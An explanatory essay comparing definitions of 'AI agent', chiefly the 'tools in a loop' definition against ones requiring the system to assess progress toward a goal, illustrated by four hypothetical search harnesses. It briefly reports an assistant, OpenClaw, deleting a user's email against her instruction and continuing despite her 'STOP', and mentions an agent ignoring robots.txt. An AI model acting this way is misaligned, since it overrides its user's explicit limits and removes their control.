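# Definitions of AI agency: using tools in a loop versus assessing progress toward a goal

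## What a definition of "AI agent" has to decide

An AI agent, in the broadest current sense, is an AI system that takes actions toward some end instead of only answering questions. It may search the web, edit files, run programs or place orders. Most such systems today are built around a language model, a program that developers train to continue text and can train further to request actions. People disagree about what else a system needs to count as an agent. Many builders now ask only that the model use tools in a loop, while others require that the system evaluate its progress toward its goal and choose its next step accordingly. Some products therefore count as agents under one definition but not the other.

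### How a language model comes to act

On its own, a language model only produces text in response to an input, called the prompt. To do anything else, it needs a program around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the engineer Michael Bolin describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle is the loop. In Codex, it ends when the model produces a message with no further tool call. The harness then returns control to the user, whether the message is a report that the work is finished or only a question.

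In each round the model has only the prompt to work from, so it can use the result of an earlier search only if the harness has kept that result in the prompt. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined for one round, and a run with hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Late in a long job, a system may be working from a condensed record of its early findings, which matters a lot if it is meant to keep track of what is still missing.

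The harness shapes behaviour so much that Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together. A definition of "agent" has to apply to that combination too, since the same model can be part of systems that behave quite differently.

### The textbook definition and the thermostat

AI researchers had a standard definition long before language models. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through actuators. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors, while a piece of software takes in keystrokes, files and network data and acts by writing files or sending data. Formally, the agent's behaviour is a function f: P* → A, which takes the full history of perceptions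 so far (a member of P*, the set of possible histories) and returns the next action from A, the set of available actions.

A thermostat meets this definition because it perceives the room's temperature and acts by switching the heater on or off. *Intelligent agents*, lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. The online textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* also attributes preferences to the thermostat, which are embedded in the device and which it need not know explicitly. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example to show how much broader the older sense of "agent" is than the current one.

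Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, and they deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. Their own example is a pocket calculator. One could describe it as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but the description would hardly help anyone understand calculators. In their survey *Intelligent Agents* (1995), Wooldridge and Jennings borrow a similar example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes that someone wants it to. This description is coherent but unnecessary, because the switch's mechanism is a simpler explanation.

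A definition this broad can work for an analyst, but it is harder to use in a field that wants to describe its own products. Researchers ran into this difficulty early. Wooldridge and Jennings report that Carl Hewitt remarked at a workshop on distributed AI that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI researchers in general. Wooldridge and Jennings thought the lack of a definition might do no harm while people were building useful things, but they also feared that "agent" would become a "noise" term. There was already commercial interest in agents, and the consultancy Ovum had predicted an industry worth some $3.5 billion by 2000. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore distinguished a weak notion of an agent from a strong one. Under the weak notion, an agent is software that runs without direct intervention, communicates with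 other agents, responds to changes and takes the initiative toward goals. The strong notion adds concepts that people normally apply to each other, such as belief and intention.

Thirty years later the software developer Simon Willison asked on Twitter for definitions of "agent" and collected 211 of them, as he recounts in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). Kapoor and colleagues treat agency as a spectrum. A system ranks higher if, among other things, it works in a more complex environment, needs less supervision, or lets the language model determine the order of its steps.

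### One request, four systems

To see the differences more easily, suppose a user asks for the name of the current chair of each of 20 public bodies. One plain search per body finds 14 of the names. Better-worded searches would find three more, and the last three bodies don't publish the name anywhere. The best honest answer would give 17 names and say that the other three could not be found.

Four systems attempt the request. All of them use the same language model and the same search tool, and only the harness differs.

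| System | What chooses the next search | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The programmer's fixed list, one search per body | The end of the list |
| Capped loop | The model | The harness, after 25 calls |
| Self-stopping loop | The model | The model, whenever it writes an answer |
| Checklist loop | The model, working from a record of which bodies are still missing | A record with no gaps, or a judgment that the remaining names are unobtainable |

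The pipeline makes its 20 searches, passes the results to the model to write up, and reports 14 names. It would make the same 20 searches even if the first had returned a page listing all the chairs.

In the capped loop, the model can respond to a failed search by rewording the query or trying the body's annual report. If it starts with one search for each body, as the pipeline does, it has five calls left to find six missing names, and it will finish with between 14 and 17 names depending on which bodies it tries. The harness stops it after 25 calls, however many names it has found. Even if it had all 20 names by the twentieth call, it would still make five unnecessary calls.

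The self-stopping loop is the hardest to predict. It is essentially the design Bolin describes for Codex. The model might write its answer after 20 searches with 14 names, or after 60 searches with 17. It might also stop after three searches and fill in the rest from what it learned in training. The harness treats all of these as normal endings because the model has written an answer.

In the checklist loop, the record has six gaps after the first 20 searches. The model works on those six, finds three, fails repeatedly on the others, judges them unobtainable and reports 17 names with the gaps marked. Real products can fall between this design and the self-stopping loop. Codex, for instance, gives its model a tool for updating a written plan, so the model can keep something like a checklist. In Bolin's account, though, the message to the user still ends the turn.

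### Three readings of "assessing progress"

The weakest meaning of a requirement that an agent assess its progress is *observation*, where the system takes in the result of its last action. Any loop of the kind Bolin describes does this automatically, because the harness puts each result into the next prompt. The pipeline doesn't meaningfully do even this, since its results reach the model only when no searches are left to choose. Russell and Norvig give the example of a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

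*Goal comparison* is stronger. The system compares what it has done with what the goal requires, for example by noting that it has found 14 of the 20 names wanted and which six are missing. This takes a record of what it has done as well as perception. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner shows why. In a world of two squares, it sucks up dirt if its present square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. Once both squares are clean, it keeps moving between them, because its rule depends only on the square it is on. Russell and Norvig count this agent as rational if moves carry no penalty. If each move loses a point, it does badly, and a better agent would stop once it was sure that both squares were clean. Research systems also face a penalty for unnecessary steps, because searches take time and money.

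However, even a simple system can compare its state with a goal, as a thermostat does when it compares the room's temperature with a target. The self-stopping loop may contain one of the most capable models in the world, but its design doesn't require any such comparison before it stops. The model may well count the missing names in its reasoning, and a good one often would, but finding out requires looking at the trace, the record of the run's reasoning, tool calls and results.

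The strongest reading is *forecast*, an estimate of whether, or how soon, the system will reach the goal. In the capped loop, a forecast at call 20 would show that the five remaining calls cannot cover six bodies unless one page names two chairs. It is harder to forecast how many names can still be found. The first round succeeded for 14 bodies out of 20, or 70 per cent, and at that rate the system would find about four of the remaining six. The true figure is three, because the first round had already taken the easy cases. The checklist loop needs a forecast to stop at all on this request, because "unobtainable" is a prediction about searches that it has not made. Without one it would resemble Russell and Norvig's sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check the nest. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches meanwhile, the wasp comes out, drags it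 back and checks again. It observes that the caterpillar has moved, but it will repeat this through dozens of interruptions without registering that the plan is failing.

A system can also assess its progress inaccurately. Suppose that one of the 17 names belongs to a chair who stepped down in the spring, and that the search returned an old page. The checklist loop ticks that body off and never goes back to it. It has compared its results with the goal as designed, but the comparison is wrong. The loop can also mark a name as unavailable after one failed search, even though the name was on the body's own website. On an easier request, where one search per body finds all 20 names, the pipeline would deliver a perfect report without assessing anything.

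Anthropic's guide to testing uses a flight booking to distinguish what an agent says from the outcome. An agent may end its run with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Russell and Norvig similarly measure success by the state of the environment, because an agent measured by its own opinion could reach perfection "simply by deluding itself". So a definition that requires an agent to judge its progress has to specify whether a system that judges badly still counts. If it does, knowing that a system is an agent gives the user very little assurance about the result. Excluding bad judges would make the answer depend on how well a system performs, so nobody could tell from its design alone whether it is an agent.

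### What buyers, testers and policymakers take a system to do

A buyer who hears "agent" will probably expect the system to keep searching for the six missing names. The pipeline will not do that, though a vendor can easily sell it as an agent. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, calls this practice "agent washing" and warns buyers of supply-chain planning software that it leads to misdirected investment and long-term lock-in. Gartner still considers plain automation well suited to repetitive tasks of low complexity. If one search per body is usually enough, the pipeline is the sensible choice. It also runs a predictable number of searches, always 20. The capped loop runs at most 25, while the other two designs have no limit unless someone adds one. Kapoor and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a system for a product should compare accuracy with cost in dollars, and the stopping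 condition affects that cost because it determines how many searches are run.

The definition determines which systems testers count. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) documented agentic systems in use at the end of 2024. They noted that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition and relied on four properties: reaching a goal without precise instructions, affecting the world directly, acting as if in pursuit of an objective, and planning over many steps. They excluded many customer-service products sold as agents, as well as systems with no meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could already search the web and summarise the results. Of the 67 systems left, only 13 (19.4 per cent) had a published safety policy. A looser or stricter definition would have changed both the number of systems and the number with a policy.

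Testers also need to know which part of a system is responsible for its success. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published coding agents, whose methods included debugging and reflecting on failed attempts, on 164 programming problems that came with example tests. They compared these agents with some very simple programs, one of which just called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the tests, with slightly more randomness each time. This program was about as accurate as the best of the published agents, and one of those agents cost over 50 times more to run. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but success is still difficult to attribute. The simple program's only check on progress was the tests supplied with each problem, and a tester who looked only at accuracy could have attributed the same success to the model's ability to reflect.

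Policy bodies draw the line in still other places. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act with some autonomy, use tools as needed for specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs. The three loops meet this description, but the pipeline does not because it doesn't adapt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that develops guidelines but does not regulate, published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* in 2026. It defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools for "discretionary actions", which fits all three loops. But the agency wanted comments only on systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. The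 four test systems only search and report, so on a natural reading the request excludes them all, including the checklist loop. This narrower scope is reasonable for a request about security, since a hijacked system does more damage if it can delete files or send payments.

Senator Mark Warner's draft bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "custodial user agent" by its authorisation rather than by how it works. The term covers software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, within limits and revocably. The definition uses the phrase "software-based agent" but leaves "agent" undefined. With the right authorisation, even the pipeline could plausibly qualify. The draft requires the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person and real-time records of actions taken, and it forbids anything inconsistent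 with the user's directions or "reasonable expectations". Those expectations will depend partly on what people think an agent is. If the 20 searches ran through the user's account on such a platform, a pipeline that returned 14 names and left out the other six without saying so could satisfy the definition and still breach the duty of care.

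## The definition "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal"

Many builders now use Willison's definition of a large language model (LLM) agent, which he settled on in September 2025: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had avoided the word "agent" for a couple of years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. In October 2024 he ran a Twitter survey, which he mentions in *Collecting replies to tweets using JavaScript* (2024), and Google's Gemini model sorted the 211 definitions he had collected into 13 groups. One reply, which he kept in his file *agents.md*, included tools but no loop: "A large language model hooked up to tools that lets it do useful things". In the software library PydanticAI, which he quotes on his page *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"*, an "agent" was a "container" holding instructions, tools and an optional output format.

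As in Codex, the model requests a tool call and the harness runs it. Willison's *How coding agents work* adds that the request is just text in an agreed format, which the harness extracts from the model's reply.

Willison thinks the loop already supplies the memory that some people insist an agent needs. The harness sends the transcript of the run back to the model each round, and this works as short-term memory. For longer-term memory, he would add tools that store and retrieve information.

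The user's instructions are in the same transcript, though, so a system can lose them as easily as it can lose a search result. In February 2026 Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, to suggest which emails it would delete and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post quoted on Willison's page *111 posts tagged "ai-agents"*, she explains that her inbox was so large that the program condensed its transcript and lost her instruction. Still running tools in a loop, the program began deleting her mail and carried on while she typed "STOP OPENCLAW".

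Willison considered specifying "a goal set by a user" but decided against it, because in products such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, one model can set the goal for another. (OpenAI's competing definition does say that the agent works on behalf of a user.) With the 20 public bodies, a lead model might hand five of them to a second loop, which would be an agent even though no user gave it a task. This makes agents hard to count, since the same request could run as one agent or as five. Boris Mann, whom Willison quotes in May 2026, compares having "11 AI agents" to having 11 browser tabs.

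### Where the wording came from

The loop is older than the definition. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave a language model three actions to use on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. The model chose each action from the context, which was the history of the run so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here each o is an observation and each a is an action. Russell and Norvig's textbook function takes only perceptions as input, but this context also includes the system's past actions, so the model's next action can depend on what it has already tried.

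ReAct introduced a larger set of actions, A ∪ L, where A contains the ordinary actions and L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation, but it goes into the context, where the model can use it in the next round. Yao and colleagues list tracking progress among the uses of thoughts, along with making plans and rewording searches.

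Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the programmer's code fixes the path in advance and calls the model at set points, whereas an agent's model directs its own process and tool use. The article describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It also says that getting "ground truth" from the environment at each step, such as the results of tool calls, is crucial for an agent to "assess its progress".

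Anthropic's definition lost the part about assessing progress as the wording got shorter. Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic's Hannah Moran defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" at the company's developer conference in May 2025. A month later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* used the phrase "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In September, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* described this as a simple definition that the company had "gravitated towards" since the 2024 post and saw the field converging on. The change was easy to miss. In December 2024, Willison had quoted the passage about assessing progress and called it a definition he could live with. He then wrote "I can live with that!" about Moran's version, which leaves progress out.

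Solomon Hykes, the founder of the software company Docker, said at an engineering conference in June 2025 that an agent is "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop". Willison (2025) called this the best definition he had seen yet, and liked that it joined the tool loop to the older academic idea of something that acts in an environment. Hykes's diagram has arrows for actions and feedback, and a dotted arrow to a box marked "Stop", but no goal. Others had already included one. Chip Huyen's January 2025 guide to agents, as Willison summarises it, describes systems that plan an approach and then run tools in a loop until they achieve a goal.

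Willison has kept his wording through 2026. In his March chapter *What is agentic engineering?*, he writes that "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and in early December his page on AI agents still described them as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic has updated its 2024 post to mention newer models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, but has kept the distinction between workflows and agents. Its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) shifts the emphasis, describing agents as making decisions autonomously and workflows as giving that autonomy some structure. An agent can therefore work inside a workflow, whereas the 2024 post mostly presented the two as alternatives.

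### What ends the loop

Most agents of this kind fit the following outline:

```
transcript = [instructions, list of tools, request]
repeat:
    reply = model(transcript)
    add reply to transcript
    for each tool call in reply:
        add run(tool call) to transcript
    if stop(transcript):
        leave the loop
return the model's report
```

The test called `stop` stands for whatever makes the harness leave the loop.

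Three of the four test systems can share nearly all of this code. They differ only in `stop`, except that the checklist loop also keeps its record of missing names in the transcript.

| System | The loop ends when |
|---|---|
| Capped loop | The transcript contains 25 tool calls |
| Self-stopping loop | The latest reply contains no tool call |
| Checklist loop | The record has no gaps, or the model has judged the remaining names unobtainable |

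Willison takes "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop is not infinite because "there is a stopping condition". On this reading, all three tests are good enough. The capped loop's test needs only a counter, so the harness can apply it without reading any search results. A limit on calls satisfies the phrase as well as a test of success does, even though the phrase seems to require a comparison with the goal.

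Toolmakers have read it the same way. In May 2026, LangChain's *Agents*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, quoted Willison's sentence and explained that the loop runs until "the model emits a final output or an iteration limit is reached". The documentation for another toolkit, Strands Agents, lists several ways for a run to end, including the model finishing its turn, someone cancelling the run, and the run using up its allowance of turns or tokens. It calls the first of these the "normal successful termination". A self-stopping run that guessed most of the names would end this way.

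A limit can still reflect some thought about the goal. Yao and colleagues capped ReAct at seven rounds on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, and at five on FEVER, a set of claims to check, because they had found that more rounds didn't help. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84 per cent on HotpotQA and 1.33 per cent on FEVER had used all their rounds. In one variant, a run that reached the cap without an answer switched to answering from the model's own knowledge. The researchers, not the model, predicted that further searching would be useless, and they applied that one prediction to every question in the set.

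More recent wordings go further than Willison's explanation and, taken literally, would require a test of success. By the end of November 2026 LangChain had rewritten its page and defined an agent as a model calling tools in a loop "until a given task is complete". Willison's March chapter similarly describes coding agents as running code "until that goal has been met". LangChain's software doesn't require such a test. According to *create_agent*, the reference page for the function that builds the loop, the process repeats until the model's reply contains no more tool calls. Without another limit, an agent that keeps calling tools will stop only after 9,999 steps, according to the rewritten page. If the model kept searching for the three names that nobody has published, it could run thousands of searches on a task that it cannot complete.

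OpenAI's Codex now has a /goal command that keeps the loop going until the system judges the goal complete or uses up a set budget of tokens, the small units of text that models process (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). The feature seems to consist mainly of prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn, which would mean that the model itself judges whether the goal is complete. If the user doesn't set a goal, the ordinary Codex loop applies.

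### The four test systems

The pipeline does not meet the definition because the model never requests any of the 20 searches. It comes close to fitting the literal wording, since a programmer might well write the searches as a loop and they do serve the user's goal. In Anthropic's terms, the pipeline is a workflow.

Under this definition, the capped loop is an agent, even if it stops at 14 names with three left to find. The self-stopping loop is almost certainly an agent too. Willison also speaks of a "bounded loop", and nothing in the self-stopping harness limits the run if the model never writes an answer. But Codex has essentially this design, and Willison gives it as a standard example of a coding agent, so he can hardly mean to exclude it. The checklist loop is an agent because its model requests the searches and its loop can end. Its record of missing names doesn't affect whether it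 qualifies.

A system can check its progress and still not be an agent. One of the workflows in Anthropic's 2024 post is the "evaluator-optimizer", in which one model call produces a result and another judges it. The post suggests using it for complex search, where the evaluator decides whether further searches are worthwhile. If an engineer added such an evaluator to the pipeline, it would list the names still missing after the first 20 searches, and the programmer's code would run a second fixed set of searches for those bodies. This system would compare its results with the goal, but it would remain a workflow because the code still determines the steps. The capped loop would still be an agent, even though its harness makes no such comparison.

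### What engineers gain from it

Anyone who can read the harness can apply this definition by checking whether the model's output determines the next tool call, whether the results go back to the model, and whether the loop has an exit. They don't have to study traces or decide how independent the system is. The definition is also useful for clarifying product descriptions. When the French company Mistral announced "autonomous systems" that could plan, use tools and take actions to achieve specific goals, Willison translated this as a system prompt plus a bundle of tools running in a loop.

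Willison argues that jargon is only useful if people can be confident that they share its meaning. He claims such agreement on his definition only among people who build with language models, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Anthropic uses nearly the same words, LangChain quoted his, and a computer science course at the University of Washington included his chapter in its spring 2026 readings.

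Agreement is weaker outside that group and isn't complete within it. In October 2025, a day after Willison accepted 2025 as the year of agents, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents would take about a decade to work properly. Karpathy meant something "almost like an employee or an intern", able to keep learning on the job. Willison agreed that such agents would not arrive in 2025, but pointed out that coding agents that were very good at running tools in a loop had already arrived. Most of their apparent disagreement came from using "agent" in different senses. Willison dislikes the employee sense because human staff can take responsibility for what they do, and he doesn't think software can.

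Checking whether a system fits the definition is also easier with access to its code. A buyer who receives only a list of 14 names can't tell whether a pipeline or a capped loop produced it, and vendors don't always show their code.

### What it leaves out

If someone asks ChatGPT or Claude to recommend restaurants in a city, it may well run several searches and read the results before answering. That is running tools in a loop to achieve a goal, though many people would call it using a chatbot. Casper and colleagues, for example, left ChatGPT-4o out of their index of agentic systems. Willison does exclude a model that merely has tools available, which Anthropic's 2024 post calls an "augmented LLM". He writes that calling this an agent never felt right to him. But a chatbot may search once for an easy question and six times for a harder one, using the same harness. If the code determines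 whether a system is an agent, the chatbot is an agent both times.

One could accept that the definition counts ordinary chatbots as agents. A chatbot that runs dozens of searches does much the same work as the self-stopping loop, and it would be odd to classify them differently because one has a chat window. But "agent" would then no longer distinguish the products sold under that name from ordinary chatbots.

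A more serious objection is that the definition doesn't require the goal to guide the steps. Suppose the capped loop's model ignored its results and searched for the same body 25 times. The harness would be unchanged, so the system would still be an agent by this definition. Real systems have come close to this. Yao and colleagues found that ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They counted this among the reasoning errors, which made up 47 per cent of the failures they examined on HotpotQA. Anthropic saw early versions of its research agents keep going when they already had sufficient results.

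ReAct also provides a rough measure of what thoughts add to a bare loop. When Yao and colleagues ran the same loop without the thoughts, its score fell from 27.4 to 25.7 per cent on HotpotQA and from 60.9 to 58.9 per cent on FEVER. Both versions are agents by Willison's definition. The differences are small, and the thoughts did more than track progress. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questioned whether interleaving thoughts with actions had helped at all. In tasks such as the text-based game AlfWorld, it traced the models' success to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the new task. Today's models are much stronger than those in either study, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

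Defenders of the definition can reply that an agent that works badly is still an agent, just as a chess program that plays badly is still a chess program. Willison writes that a simple tool loop takes a few dozen lines of code and a good one takes much more work. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) treats that extra work as a skill for engineers to learn. He advises them to pick problems with clear success criteria, choose suitable tools, supply automated tests where they can, and limit the damage an agent can do. When he let Claude Code investigate slow start-up times on a hosting service, he gave it a dedicated account with a $5 budget.

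I think this reply works against the complaint that the definition admits loops that perform badly.

It works less well against the objection about guidance, because the capped loop and the checklist loop differ in design as well as in performance. The checklist loop has a mechanism for comparing its results with the goal, which is as easy to see in the code as the loop itself. A definition could require such a mechanism without requiring that it work well. Willison's definition does not require one, which is reasonable for engineers who mainly want to know how a system is built. A buyer who wants to know whether the system will keep looking for the six missing names also has to ask what `stop` tests.

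## The definition "does work independently on behalf of the user"

OpenAI described an AI agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user" in the press pack for its October 2025 developer conference. Willison (2025), who had recently settled on the tool-loop definition, complained that OpenAI was continuing to "muddy the waters" with much vaguer definitions.

OpenAI had been using similar words since at least January 2025, when it launched Operator, a product that operated a web browser for its customers. In the launch video, which Willison quotes in his collection, chief executive Sam Altman said, "You give them a task and they go off and do it." Operator was less independent than this suggests, since it often asked the user to confirm before it continued, and OpenAI's demonstrators took over to enter credit card details.

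OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, published in April 2025 for product and engineering teams, gives the fullest version of this definition. It begins, "Agents are systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf." OpenAI's developer site still carried that sentence in 2026. However, OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* leaves out the user and describes a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal" within limits that humans set.

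These sentences describe delegation, which is what most customers care about. None of them mentions a loop, so an engineer can't check whether a system meets them by reading its harness. Three Stanford researchers, Genasci Smith, Wu and King, specify that the user delegates the goal and the agent chooses the actions. OpenAI's short sentences include only the delegation.

### Where progress assessment comes back in

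According to OpenAI's practical guide, an agent's model manages the "workflow", meaning whatever steps meet the user's goal. Anthropic uses the same word for a path that the programmer fixes in advance. The model "recognizes when a workflow is complete" and can correct its own actions. If it fails, it can halt and return control to the user.

An agent needs much more than independence to recognise that its work is finished or to halt on failure. It must compare its results with the goal, and halting can also require it to predict whether continuing would succeed, as in the case of the three names that nobody has published.

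The checklist loop does all of this. The self-stopping loop may or may not. The capped loop can't end its run based on such a judgment, so a strict reading of the longer text excludes it, although the one-sentence definition includes it.

OpenAI probably didn't mean it so strictly. The same guide lists errors and a maximum number of turns among the common ways a run ends. With OpenAI's software kit, a run ends when the model calls a designated final-output tool or replies without calling any tool, and neither event shows that the work is complete. The guide's sample run has an agent name the capital of the USA, which a model would almost certainly do in one reply, even though the guide says that "single-turn LLMs" are not agents.

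The list is easier to defend as a description of a good agent, since OpenAI says it is what allows an agent to act "reliably and consistently". It also shows why independence and progress assessment tend to occur together. A person who supervises every step can decide when the work is done. Without that person, either the system must decide or a fixed rule must determine when to stop.

### Who the work is for

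OpenAI's phrase combines three ideas: a principal (the person the system works for), independence from supervision, and duration, which Altman's "go off and do it" implies. Two ordinary services that don't need a language model help to separate these ideas. A bank standing order pays the same sum to the same person every month until the customer cancels it. A scheduled search alert runs a saved query each morning and emails any new results.

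Both services have a principal, and so did some of the earliest software agents. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the KnowMeBots*, describes a 1988 proposal by the internet pioneers Bob Kahn and Vint Cerf for programs called "Knowbots", which would do research on a user's behalf. The user's own system would build a Knowbot and send it from database to database, carrying its search plans and intermediate results.

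IBM's definition from the 1990s came even closer to OpenAI's. Franklin and Graesser (1996) quote it in a survey of definitions in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*. Under IBM's definition, agents carry out operations "on behalf of a user or another program" with some independence, using some knowledge of the user's goals or desires. Willison left the user out of his own definition because one model can set the goal for another, a case that IBM's "or another program" covers.

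Franklin and Graesser traced the definitions they had collected to two common uses of the word "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. Since nobody can act for someone else without acting, they defined only acting. They describe an autonomous agent as part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", affecting what it senses later. Such an agent can pursue its own goals and its user's at once, because Franklin and Graesser allow a designer to supply the agenda.

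Whitt keeps both senses and treats each as a scale. "Agenticity" is a system's capability to act, and "agentiality" is the degree to which it has authority to represent a person. In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, Reisman and Whitt (2024) put the question about authority as "whom does it serve?" A standing order has almost no agenticity but high agentiality, because the customer has told the bank exactly what to pay. A very capable shopping assistant could have high agenticity but low agentiality if it quietly favours sellers that pay its maker. Whitt calls such assistants "double agents", a term he takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. He argues that the two scales should rise together, so that a more capable system needs a closer relationship with its user, and a closer relationship entitles it to do more.

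The phrase "on behalf of the user" doesn't settle whom the agent works for, because the user and the principal can be different people. One sample prompt in OpenAI's guide sets up a call-centre agent and calls the customer the "user". Another of its examples is an agent that decides whether to approve a refund. The customer may be the one typing, but this agent works for the shop, which might prefer to refuse the refund. The definition still holds if the shop counts as the real user, but the customer can't tell from the word "agent" whose side the system is on.

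Companies also rely on the phrase when they deal with outsiders. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reports that the search company Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch web pages for a user. Perplexity uses this argument to justify ignoring robots.txt, the file a website uses to ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all of its pages. Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent. This dispute is about what a user's authority entitles a program to do on someone else's site, and it doesn't depend on whether Comet runs tools in a loop.

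### Independence and duration

Independence can mean that nobody supervises the system, or that the system chooses its own steps. A standing order is independent only in the first sense, because it can run for ten years without anyone looking at it but never chooses its own steps.

Franklin and Graesser noticed the same ambiguity in IBM's definition. They asked whether "some degree of independence" would cover a payroll program, and what would follow if the program called itself on a certain day of the month. Their own definition excludes an ordinary payroll program for two reasons: its output doesn't normally affect what it senses later, and it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until something calls it again. They accept that a thermostat meets their definition. The standing order is a borderline case because it is inactive between payments, but each payment reduces the balance available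 for the next.

The search alert is a realistic example. A January article in Fortune (2025) described Tasks, a new ChatGPT feature for reminders and summaries of current events, as OpenAI's "first rendition of agents". Later that month, OpenAI instead called Operator its first agent. Both products can work while the user does something else, so the difference must be how much the system decides along the way.

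Duration is the weakest of the three ideas. The standing order outlasts any research system, while a self-stopping loop that ends unsuccessfully after three searches might finish in under a minute. Franklin and Graesser's "over time" is about continuity more than length. They say that a spell checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent, but one that monitored typing and corrected mistakes as they occurred might well be. A long run matters mainly because errors have more time to build up before anyone sees them.

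| System | Has a principal | Runs unsupervised | Chooses its own steps | Can end the run by judging the work finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Yes | For years | No | No |
| Search alert | Yes | For months | No | No |
| Pipeline | Yes | For one request | No | No |
| Capped loop | Yes | For one request | Yes | No |
| Self-stopping loop | Yes | For one request | Yes | Yes, but it may stop without judging |
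| Checklist loop | Yes | For one request | Yes | Yes |

Read literally, the press-pack sentence fits all six test systems. The practical guide also requires an agent to use a language model to control the steps, which excludes the standing order, the alert and the pipeline. With that requirement, OpenAI's definition covers the same three systems as Willison's. It also specifies that the agent works for a user, which matters for questions of loyalty and permission but doesn't help distinguish the test systems.

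### Agency as a matter of degree

If independence comes in degrees, agency may do so too. OpenAI's own researchers had taken this view before the company began selling agents. In December 2023 Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, introduced "agenticness", which is higher the better a system can adapt in order to reach complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. As Whitt summarises the paper, it has four components:

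- Goal complexity is the range and depth of what the system can do.
- Environmental complexity covers how many domains and stakeholders it can handle, and over what time horizons.
- Adaptability is its ability to react to novel or unexpected circumstances.
- Independent execution is how little human intervention it needs.

Earlier that year, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, had listed four characteristics that are also matters of degree: underspecification (freedom in how to reach the goal), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning, which can include making predictions over a long horizon. Casper and colleagues later used these four characteristics to choose systems for their index. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 spectrum overlaps with both lists.

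None of the three accounts includes assessing progress as a separate factor. Adaptability comes close, because a system must observe an unexpected result before reacting to it. Long-term planning can include prediction, but forecasting next year's rainfall would count as much as forecasting whether the remaining names can be found. The accounts also omit the question of authority. Whitt points out that Shavit and colleagues discuss whether a system follows its user's goals but don't directly address whether it has valid authorisation to act for that person.

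A graded account also has to combine several factors into one ranking. One system is clearly more agentic than another if it scores at least as high on all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics and higher on at least one. By this test, the checklist loop is more agentic than the pipeline because it has more freedom in how it reaches the goal and its decisions depend on one another, while both systems affect the world equally little.

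The checklist loop doesn't clearly rank above the standing order, however. It has far more freedom, but the standing order has a more direct impact because it moves money with no human in between. Ranking the two would require deciding how much weight to give each characteristic. Chan and colleagues write that the characteristics go with increasing agency "especially in combination", which suggests that a high score on one shouldn't make up for low scores on the rest, but doesn't provide a formula for weighing them.

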